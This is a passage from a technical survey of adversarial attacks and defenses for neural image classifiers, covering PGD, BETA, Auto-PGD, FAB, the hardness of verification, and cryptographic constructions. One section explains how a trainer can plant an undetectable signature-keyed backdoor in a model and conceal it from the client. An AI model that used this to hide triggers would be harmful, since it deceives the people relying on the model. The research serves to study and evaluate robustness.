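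The theorem applies only if some perturbation pushes the score below zero by at least 2(1 − α)νG, where G is the proof's bound on how fast the score can change. When α ≤ 1/2, the score must therefore fall to −νG or lower. A correctly classified input starts with a score above zero, and a perturbation of length ν can lower it by at most νG, so the score can't fall that far. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for correctly classified inputs unless α is above 1/2, and for ordinary ReLU units α is 0. At α = 1 the required margin is zero, but the network is then linear, and PGD was already exact in that case.

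Mianjy and Arora point out that PGD can take arbitrarily long to find the best attack if that attack barely flips the network's decision.

Their experiments also show how a search can fail even when the objective is sound. With two classes, cross-entropy and the reflected loss both rise as s falls, so the same perturbation maximizes both. They used ordinary PGD in a ball of radius 2 to train a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its error rate was 0.2% under that attack and 3.4% when the attack used the reflected loss instead. The size of the gradient probably explains the difference. Where the network is confident and correct, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, so steps proportional to it hardly change the input, while the gradient of the reflected loss stays large. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient gave the same error rates with both losses. The 2017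 version of PGD uses the sign, so it largely avoids this problem.

### When the maximum of the loss is not an error

With three or more classes, a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can still miss an error. Suppose the first class is correct and the threat set contains these two points:

| Probabilities of the three classes | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.916 | correct |
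| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.799 | wrong |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first point and reports that the attack failed. Both losses lie between ln 2 and ln 3, where the loss alone does not determine whether the network classifies a point correctly.

This range widens with the number of classes. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, compare two predictions. One splits probability almost evenly over K classes, with the correct class slightly ahead, and has a loss near ln K. The other splits it almost evenly between two classes, with the correct class slightly behind, and has a loss near ln 2. With 1,000 classes, the loss is about 6.9 for the correctly classified point and 0.7 for the misclassified one.

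The mismatch can also arise in an ordinary threat set. Mianjy and Arora take a classifier whose three scores are the three input values, at the point (3, 2, 1), and allow perturbations of length up to 0.7078. Adding (−0.501, 0.5, 0) gives the second class the highest score, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.799. Adding (−0.509, 0.48, 0.10) leaves the first class ahead but gives a higher loss, 0.806, because it also raises the third class's score. They ranked the perturbations on a fine grid by each of two losses, and far more of the top-ranked ones changed the decision under the reflected loss than under cross-entropy. They had chosen a close case, since changing the decision takes a perturbation of length at least 0.7071, just under the 0.7078 limit.

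If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy is below ln 2, no perturbation in the threat set causes an error, however poorly the loss ranks perturbations above that level. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that replacing classification error with cross-entropy "voids all guarantees" on the trained network's robustness. Their objection matters for networks whose losses stay above ln 2 on many images, such as the CIFAR-10 networks.

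Their remedy is to give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, define the margin

M_j(δ) = score of class j − score of the correct class

at the perturbed input, and maximize it over both δ and j. If the largest margin is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes a misclassification. If it is negative, no perturbation in the threat set does. This equivalence is exact and holds for any network. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy at the perturbation found, so the two sides pursue different objectives, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

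However, the equivalence requires the true maximum of each margin, which for a neural network is as hard to find as the maximum of the loss. Robey and his co-authors therefore use gradient steps here as well. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. This corrects the attacker's objective, but failing to find an adversarial example still doesn't prove that none exists.

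BETA is a somewhat stronger test of a network than PGD. An 18-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on ten-step PGD had an accuracy of 45.91% under 40 steps of PGD and 43.64% under BETA with ten steps per search. BETA needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, so it used 90 steps per image. On nine networks from a public leaderboard, accuracy under BETA with 30 steps per search differed by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points from accuracy under AutoAttack, which also includes an attack aimed at particular wrong classes.

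PGD and BETA both use only gradients, so the modest 2.3-point gap between them on this network suggests that PGD on cross-entropy is not quite the strongest first-order attack.

Changing the attack's objective matters less in training. Under BETA, the best network trained on ten-step BETA reached 44.54% accuracy, compared with 43.64% for the best one trained on PGD. Mianjy and Arora trained CIFAR-10 networks with an attack that maximized a reflected loss for the most likely wrong class. At ε = 8/255, their accuracy under a long PGD attack was within 0.13 percentage points of that of networks trained in the usual way.

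### Whether each training step lowers the worst case

Training must also change the network's parameters in a direction that lowers the inner maximum. For this, Mądry and his co-authors used the gradient of the loss at the perturbation PGD finds, which they justified with Danskin's theorem (1966). If exactly one perturbation attains the inner maximum and the loss is smooth in the parameters, the gradient at that perturbation equals the gradient of the inner maximum. They added a corollary that when several perturbations attain the maximum, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers it.

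Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a simple counterexample. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the inner maximum is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so according to the corollary, lowering θ should reduce |θ|, but any decrease from 0 raises it. In this example θ = 0 is already the best value. In other cases, two perturbations can tie for the maximum, and a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at the other.

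Even an attack that always found the exact worst case would not ensure that each training step reduces the worst-case loss. An inexact attack weakens the justification further. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) stresses that the theorem needs a true maximizer and that the gradient at a wrong point can be zero, which would halt training. These problems with training do not affect the ln 2 guarantee for a finished network or any measurement of that network.

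The error seems to do little harm in practice. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, by Latorre and his co-authors, proposes a corrected direction and reports faster early gains in robustness for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a common rescaling of values between layers). Ordinary PGD training still does better for the usual networks with ReLU and batch normalization, and the paper acknowledges that current theory cannot explain why.

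Adversarial training may never converge, even for a linear classifier, whose inner maximum is easy to compute. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for an idealized version of training, in which attacker and defender take turns and each responds optimally to the other's last move. In real training, the defender changes the parameters only slightly at each turn.

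*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, for very wide networks, training brings the loss under the training attack down to roughly the lowest worst-case loss available near the initial weights. If the training attack is PGD, this means PGD will fail against the trained network. Other attacks may still succeed, because the theorem does not limit how far PGD's loss falls below the inner maximum.

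### From training images to new ones

The training objective covers only the training images, so a network could have an inner maximum below ln 2 on every one of them and still be easy to attack on images outside the training set.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this gap is large in practice. Training very large networks for a long time does surprisingly little harm to accuracy on new data in ordinary deep learning, but in adversarial training it substantially lowers robust accuracy on test images. This robust overfitting occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with perturbations limited either per pixel or by Euclidean length. None of the classical and modern remedies they tried, such as regularization and data augmentation, did significantly better by itself than stopping early.

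Robust overfitting leaves the network able to resist PGD on its training images, but much of that resistance does not carry over to new images. The catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training leaves the network unable to resist PGD even on its training images.

Robey and his co-authors argue that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong objective. They compared each network at its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, with the same network at the end of training. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

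| Attack during training | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| ten-step PGD | 46.74% | 39.90% |
| five-step BETA | 44.02% | 43.22% |
| ten-step BETA | 45.67% | 45.39% |
| twenty-step BETA | 49.96% | 48.67% |

The PGD-trained network lost nearly seven points of robust accuracy from its peak, while the BETA-trained ones lost between 0.3 and 1.3. TRADES and MART, two other variants of adversarial training, lost 5.5 and 8.0 points. This is good evidence that BETA training reduces robust overfitting for the one architecture and dataset tested.

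The CIFAR-10 experiments are weaker evidence for the proposed cause of robust overfitting. If that cause is right, robust overfitting should not occur in two-class problems, because the same perturbation then maximizes both the margin and the cross-entropy. The experiments do not test this. Other changes also help. Dabouei and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, changed how training updates the parameters and reported less robust overfitting across a range of existing methods.

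In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found that, for a class of visible perturbations, adversarial training helps when data are plentiful but can lower robust accuracy on test images when data are scarce.

Robust overfitting is avoidable in principle. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that large networks exist that fit the adversarial training set almost perfectly and are still robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the data and perturbation size meet certain conditions. They also find that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable. Their proof constructs such networks directly, so it leaves open whether training with PGD would produce one.

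## How hard it is to find the true worst case

Proving robustness requires the inner maximum or an upper bound on it, and PGD provides neither. Complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives strong reasons to think that no fast method can find the exact worst case for every network.

The theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, and here the question is whether the threat set contains a perturbation that gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one. Anyone who has such a perturbation can confirm that the answer is yes by running the network on it. Proving that the answer is no means ruling out infinitely many perturbations, and no known type of short proof works for every network.

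NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, with a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast method, an assumption written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

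In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that verifies networks built from relu units. In an appendix, they argued that the problem it solves is NP-complete. That problem allows any linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, so it includes the question of whether any attack in the threat set succeeds.

### A logic formula as a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true.

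Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause (x1 or not x2 or x3) then becomes

c = 1 − relu(1 − (x1 + (1 − x2) + x3))

The only assignment that violates this clause is x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0. The three literals then add up to 0, relu returns 1, and c is 0. Under any other assignment, the literals add up to 1, 2 or 3, relu returns 0, and c is 1. Without the relu, a clause with three true literals would count three times and could offset a violated clause.

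A final unit adds the values of c. With m clauses, the total is m if every clause is satisfied and lower otherwise. Deciding whether any input brings the output to m is therefore the same as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

So far this assumes that every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 1/2, every literal is 1/2, each clause adds up to 1.5, and the output is m even for a formula that contradicts itself. Katz and his co-authors tried to exclude such inputs with an extra unit for each variable, which computes

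relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε (here just a small constant, unrelated to the threat set). They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. But at x = 1/2 both terms are zero, so 1/2 passes too.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found this error and showed that every x between 0 and 1 passes the test. They replaced the extra unit with

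relu(1/2 − x) + relu(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and his co-authors repaired the same step in a different way in a later version of their paper.

The argument that the problem belongs to NP had a gap as well. Katz and colleagues used the harmful input as the short proof of a "yes" answer, but they set no limit on its length, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. The network is linear once these are fixed, so linear programming can, in polynomial time, find a suitable input or show that none exists. The theorem holds with both repairs.

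### How little it takes to be hard

In an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange reduced the construction to one hidden layer and one output. For n variables the network computes

g(x) = Σ |x_i − 1/2| − Σ relu(1 − s_k)

where s_k is the sum of the three literals in clause k, and two relu units together compute each |x_i − 1/2|. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when all inputs are 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only when every clause adds up to at least 1. The maximum of g is therefore n/2 if some assignment satisfies the formula, and one can check that it is at least 1 lower if none does.

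This is an ordinary robustness problem in which the threat set is the box with ε = 1/2 around an input whose values are all 1/2. Let g be the score for the wrong class, and let the network misclassify when g exceeds n/2 − 1/2. Some perturbation in the box then causes a misclassification exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Shrinking the threat set does not remove the difficulty. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even with one hidden layer, it is hard to verify that a ReLU network keeps its output below a threshold, for any set of inputs that contains an open region, however small. The difficulty disappears without the ReLU units, because these verification questions become linear programs for purely linear networks, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes. This is consistent with PGD's exactness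 on linear classifiers.

These results imply that if PGD found a harmful perturbation in every ReLU network that has one, it could be used to solve 3-SAT. With a polynomial number of steps and restarts, it would do so in polynomial time. So unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm, PGD must miss harmful perturbations in some ReLU networks. It could still find one in every PGD-trained network that has one.

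### Approximate answers

For many hard problems, a fast method can at least get close to the answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, asked whether a fast method can closely approximate the length of the shortest harmful perturbation. They measured length in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. If the true length is r0 and a verifier guarantees only that perturbations within a smaller length r are harmless, its answer is off by a factor of r0/r.

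They prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation factor smaller than roughly ln n on every ReLU network with n neurons. The theorem concerns the limit of large n, but for scale, ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons. The same bound applies to some methods slower than polynomial time under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

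The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element of a collection. In the simplified version with inputs of 0 or 1, each set becomes an input and each element becomes a unit that computes 1 − relu(1 − the sum of the inputs whose sets contain it). The network's output is positive only when every element is covered. The inputs start at 0, and choosing a set means changing its input to 1, so the length of the shortest harmful perturbation is the size of the smallest cover. Set cover was already known to be hard to approximate within this factor.

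If the norm limits each pixel separately, an attack that can change one input by 1 can change every input by 1. It can therefore choose all the sets in the construction, which makes the problem trivial. So this construction doesn't show that finding the worst case is hard for the box-shaped threat sets used with PGD.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns a formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer. The network's maximum over the box of inputs between 0 and 1 is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with u = 0 from formulas where u is at least a tenth of m. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can estimate the maximum over a box to better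 than 10% on every network. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that when the inputs may take any real values, no such method can approximate the maximum to within any constant factor either.

These limits apply to relaxations too. Any relaxation that runs in polynomial time must give a loose bound on some networks.

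### Few inputs, many layers and noisy weights

The networks in these proofs have as many inputs as the formula has variables, so verification might be hard only because there are many inputs. If so, it could be fast for networks with few inputs, or for attacks that vary an image along only a few directions.

A relu network is linear within each of many regions of input space, so the simplest exact method is to list all the regions and solve a linear program in each one. For d inputs, L layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions is at most of order n^((L − 1)d). With one hidden layer (L = 2) of 1,000 neurons, this expression is a million for two inputs and 10^30 for ten.

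Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no method can limit the effect of d to a constant multiplier and leave the power of n unchanged, even for networks with one hidden layer. With such a method, going from two inputs to ten might multiply the running time by a large number, but that number would be the same for every network size. The proof encodes the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph as a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. Under the exponential time hypothesis, listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

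Depth alone can make the problem hard. The same paper proves that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, provided the number of layers is unlimited. A one-dimensional threat set like the one in the toy problem therefore does not guarantee an easy search.

Exact verification can probably stay hard even when a network's weights don't line up exactly, as trained weights never would. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on specially built problems but fast on average once someone adds a little random noise to them. Soltanalian's mathematical analysis adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight of a network whose weights lie between −1 and 1. If the network encodes a formula with m clauses, the correct answer to the verification question survives the noise with probability at least 1 −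 e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average after such noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomized method for every problem in NP.

This rules out one reason real networks might be easy to verify. But the starting network still encodes a deliberately difficult formula, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### Why trained networks may be easier

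An NP-hardness proof shows that every fast method fails on some networks, but not that such failures are common. Sälzer and Lange's repair suggests what makes a network easy to check. Their short proof lists which relu units are on and which are off, so only the units that can switch within the threat set need guessing. If k units can switch, solving at most 2^k linear programs determines exactly whether any attack in the threat set succeeds. That is about a million programs for 20 such units, which a computer can solve, but about 2 × 10^90 for 300.

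A smaller threat set leaves fewer units free to switch, and training can also affect that number. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 relu units and only five inputs. Reluplex always had to branch on far fewer than 300 units. Still, one robustness check took six seconds at ε = 0.01 and about four hours at ε = 0.1.

But PGD may still fail on a network that is easy to analyse. One example is Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network for a formula with 100 three-literal clauses that share no variables, which gives the network 300 inputs. The formula is trivial to satisfy, since it needs only one true literal in each clause.

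PGD treats each clause separately. When the three literals in a clause add up to more than 1, PGD pushes each of them away from 1/2 towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If all three started below 1/2, they decrease until their sum falls below 1. The gradient is then zero, because any gain from satisfying the clause is exactly cancelled by the loss from moving an input towards 1/2, so PGD stops with the clause unsatisfied.

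Each clause comes out wrong for one random start in eight, so all 100 come out right with probability (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. Even 100,000 restarts, as many as Mądry and colleagues ran per image, would all miss the harmful perturbations about 85% of the time. A very simple attack that switches one input at a time between 0 and 1, and keeps any change that raises the score, finds one within 300 changes.

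That attack needs only the network's outputs, so PGD is far from the best first-order attack on this network. The example is hand-made, so it does not refute the first-order claim, but it does show that we could not conclude that PGD finds the worst case for PGD-trained networks just because they are easy to verify.

The difficulty of finding the worst case also limits attackers. If a harmful perturbation exists but would take a thousand years to find, the network is safe in practice even though nobody can prove it. But attacking is still easier than certifying, because an attacker who needs only one failure can choose the images where the search is easiest, while high certified accuracy requires a separate proof for nearly every image.

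### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues compared their assumption that attackers use only first-order methods to the assumption in modern cryptography that attackers have limited computing time. An attacker with unlimited time could find a secret key by trying every possibility, but no real attacker has that much time. They said they based their own limit on optimization methods instead, partly because researchers did not yet understand the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems well.

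The comparison is apt in one respect. Harmful inputs may exist under both approaches, and both rely on nobody finding them. An isolated peak in the loss that no gradient attack reaches corresponds to a key that no one can guess.

The analogy with cryptography fails because the first-order limit restricts which methods an attacker may use. Cryptography limits only how much an attacker can compute, so its guarantees also cover methods that nobody has invented yet. The first-order limit allows only attacks that rely on gradients, so it excludes an exact verifier even when the verifier could find an adversarial example for a small network in a minute.

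The evidence for the first-order claim is experimental. Cryptographers, by contrast, usually prove that anyone who broke their scheme could also solve a specific problem, such as factoring large numbers, that mathematicians have long failed to solve quickly. The problem must be hard for almost every randomly chosen key, because a scheme that is secure only for the keys that are hardest to break is useless. No one has given such a proof for PGD-trained networks, and NP-hardness can't replace one because it concerns only the networks whose worst case is hardest to find.

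### Robustness only against efficient attackers

However, a classifier can have real cryptographic security. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) built learning problems in which harmful perturbations exist but no efficient attacker can find them. Their threat set limits how many entries of the input the attacker may change, but not how much each one changes.

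The construction starts with any classifier that makes few mistakes on ordinary inputs but many under attack. It attaches a digital signature to every input, a short string that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. The new classifier rejects an input as tampered with if the signature doesn't match it, and otherwise answers as the original classifier would.

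Changing only the signature doesn't change the classifier's answer. An attacker who changes the rest of the input needs a new valid signature, which is infeasible for any efficient attacker to forge. With unlimited time, an attacker can try every possible signature, and because signatures are short, the forged input still differs from the original in few places. The classifier's error rate is therefore low against efficient attackers but almost as high as the original classifier's against those with unlimited time.

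The public key also needs protection, because an attacker could replace it with one whose private key they know. Garg and his co-authors create a fresh pair of keys for each input, encode the public key with an error-correcting code, and attach it to the input. The code spreads the key over so many entries that replacing it would exceed the attacker's limit. The classifier then contains no secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading its parameters.

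The construction requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and the short signatures require functions that take exponential time to invert. Cryptographers widely assume that such functions exist. A second construction, for a two-class problem, doesn't need the option to reject an input. Its error rate is close to zero against efficient attackers and about one half, no better than guessing, against attackers with unlimited computing power.

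Here no efficient attack succeeds, including PGD, yet harmful perturbations exist. Garg and colleagues call it an open question whether such a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers is possible for practical tasks like image classification. They prove that if efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and there is an efficient way to generate its data, then one can use that classifier to generate logic formulas that almost always have a solution that no efficient method can find. An image classifier with many harmful perturbations that no efficient attack can find would therefore be a source of cryptographic hardness, which would be surprising for a network whose training involved no cryptography.

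### Backdoors that need a key

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used signatures for the opposite purpose. In their scenario, a client pays someone to train a classifier, and the trainer secretly builds in a backdoor. The classifier checks small details of each input for a valid signature. Ordinary inputs don't contain one, so the classifier behaves normally on them. The trainer, who holds the private key, can slightly change any input to embed a valid signature, which makes the classifier change its answer.

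This method of planting a backdoor works on any model and requires only a secure signature scheme. No efficient tester who can only query the classifier can distinguish it from one without the backdoor. Someone who reads the code might notice the signature check, but would still need the private key to exploit it. PGD would not find the inputs that trigger the backdoor either, because it can't forge a signature by following gradients.

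For certain models that learn from randomly generated features, Goldwasser and her co-authors also construct a backdoor that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, is undetectable even to someone with the model's full description, including its weights and training data. To plant it, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Whether a classifier with such a backdoor is robust to every attack depends on whether the attacker has the key. An attacker without the key can't use the backdoor to do better than PGD, but one with the key can change the classifier's output on any input. Every efficient published attack could therefore fail even though the threat set contains a harmful perturbation.

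Both groups put the cryptography in deliberately. Their results show that such classifiers are possible, but give no reason to think that PGD training produces them by accident.

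## Re-testing trained networks with AutoAttack

Networks built for a proof show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens in networks trained as defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested 49 published networks with a stronger set of attacks, which they named AutoAttack, and compared the results with the accuracy reported in each original paper. AutoAttack contains two versions of an improved PGD, an attack named FAB that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

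### Why plain PGD stalls

The usual PGD attack uses a fixed step size. If it moves a pixel 2 units at a time, it can jump back and forth across a narrow peak in the loss without landing near the top. Very small steps can climb the peak but don't move the pixel far. For example, 100 steps of ε/100 move a pixel by at most ε, half the width of the box.

Croce and Hein measured the effect on several networks, including the PGD-trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous move to each new one, at seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. At every step size, the loss levelled off below the value their improved version of PGD reached. The runs in the 2017 loss-surface experiment may therefore all have stopped before reaching the peaks of the loss. But the higher loss changed few classifications. With 100 steps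 and five restarts, the improved version lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network only from 44.83% to 44.56%.

The cross-entropy loss can cause a much worse failure. Write z_i for the score the network gives class i, p_i for the resulting probability, and y for the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i

where the sum covers the wrong classes. When the network is confident and correct, both terms nearly vanish. Using only the sign of the gradient gets around this, unless the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero.

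Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 12, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The wrong classes then share about 0.00002 of the probability, and PGD still has a gradient to follow. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the network's decision on any input, so the same perturbations still fool it. But the probability of the second class falls to about 10^−48, which is below the smallest positive number in the usual single-precision arithmetic, about 10^−45. The computed gradient is therefore zero, and PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it takes.

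Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found this failure in a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained without adversarial examples. The network kept 90.2% accuracy at ε = 8/255 under PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Dividing its scores by a million left every decision unchanged, but accuracy under the same attack fell to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. Pang and colleagues had noticed that cross-entropy worked poorly for attacking their network and had used their own loss instead, but they still reported 31.4% accuracy.

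### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's improved version, Auto-PGD, chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the box, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
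- the best loss so far has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change at that check.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. Large early steps explore the box, and small later ones refine the best point found. With ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, steps start at 16 units and can shrink to a sixteenth of a unit. The user chooses only the number of steps.

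The halving rule cannot help when the gradient points towards the wrong peak. In the toy problem, a run from d = −0.3 jumps straight to d = −1 and stays there, and a run from d = 0.4 still has no gradient to follow. Auto-PGD misses the harmful region from nine in ten starting points, just as PGD did.

### The Difference of Logits Ratio loss

To prevent the gradient from vanishing, Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Logits are the scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss is

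DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the numerator and denominator by ten, and a constant added to all scores cancels out in both. In the example above, the loss is −11/12 before and after the rescaling. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and is positive only when the network is wrong.

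The numerator of the DLR loss is the Carlini–Wagner loss, which also tracks the network's decision directly but still depends on the scale of the logits. Across the networks in the study, attacks using the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21 points worse than attacks using DLR, and at most 5 points better.

Because of the denominator, the DLR loss tends to be higher at points where one wrong class is close to the correct one and the third class is far behind. In the earlier three-class example, cross-entropy was higher for a correctly classified point with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 than for a misclassified one with 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Their DLR losses are −1 and about 0.05, so an attacker who maximizes DLR chooses the misclassified point.

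AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which tries to raise the score of one chosen wrong class t above that of the correct class:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (highest score − average of the third- and fourth-highest)

The denominator must differ because the original one would fix the loss at −1 whenever t had the third-highest score. Auto-PGD runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unperturbed image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR and ImageNet networks, nine targeted runs beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12.5 points. On MNIST the untargeted runs usually did better.

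### FAB

Unlike PGD, FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, then compares its size with ε.

At each step FAB approximates the network by a linear function. If the correct class leads a wrong class by a margin g, the linear approximation puts the boundary between them at a per-pixel distance of

|g| / ‖∇g‖₁

For example, if the margin is 2 and the absolute values of its gradient add up to 100, every pixel must change by 0.02, or about 5/255. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both numbers by ten, so the distance stays the same.

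FAB moves to the estimated decision boundary and slightly past it, while a small pull towards the original image keeps the perturbation short. If the new point is misclassified, FAB records its distance, moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and starts again from there, so it can follow the boundary towards the closest misclassified point. A short search along the line back to the original image then shortens the perturbation further. Because FAB returns a distance, one run gives the accuracy at every ε.

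Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five perturbation sizes each, using 100 restarts for each attack. With a limit on the change to each pixel, these two quite different gradient attacks were nearly equally strong. The networks' average accuracy was 45.47% under FAB and 46.07% under PGD. FAB was far stronger when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the perturbation (35.57% against 44.94%) or to the sum of its absolute changes (29.46% against 49.51%). These averages include a network trained only against per-pixel changes, on which PGD did especially badly under the other two limits.

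### Combining the attacks

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once on cross-entropy and nine times on targeted DLR, then FAB for nine target classes, with 100 steps per run. That is up to 1,900 gradient steps per image, plus Square Attack's 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if every run fails on it.

Taking the worst case for each image matters because attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.75% accuracy under both Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and FAB, and 44.28% under the targeted version of Auto-PGD, but 44.04% under the full ensemble. The ensemble also helps when one of its attacks fails. On at least one network, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. For the targeted version, the largest such gap was under 12 points.

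### Results by training method

Of the 49 networks, 43 were tested with a per-pixel limit on perturbations and six with a limit on their Euclidean length. For 48 of the networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the original paper reported 52.81% after an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Some original papers used only part of the test set, so small differences may partly reflect the choice of images.

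Croce and Hein also tested nine settings of networks with random components. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure in all nine, and more than 10 points lower in seven.

These totals combine networks trained in very different ways, so they cannot directly test claims about PGD-trained networks. Several of the networks can be sorted by the attack used in training. Rice and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with standard PGD, as Mądry and colleagues had. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) published *robustness package*, a software library for adversarial training. Its worked example uses 20 attack steps, though it limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

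Others used attacks that need less computation, such as the random-start FGSM of Wong and colleagues. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi and colleagues compute perturbations from gradients that the parameter update needs anyway, so the attack adds almost no computation.

Two further networks departed more from the 2017 recipe. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, ignored the labels when perturbing images. They took one step that pushed the network's internal features for a whole batch of images away from those of the unperturbed batch. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, perturbed images in one step towards the most likely wrong class and also moved some of the probability in the training labels from the correct class to the others.

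The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255. Croce and Hein obtained the plain PGD figures themselves, using 100 steps with five restarts at the most effective of three fixed step sizes.

| Network | Attack during training | Published | Plain PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | seven-step PGD | 47.04% | 44.83% | 44.04% |
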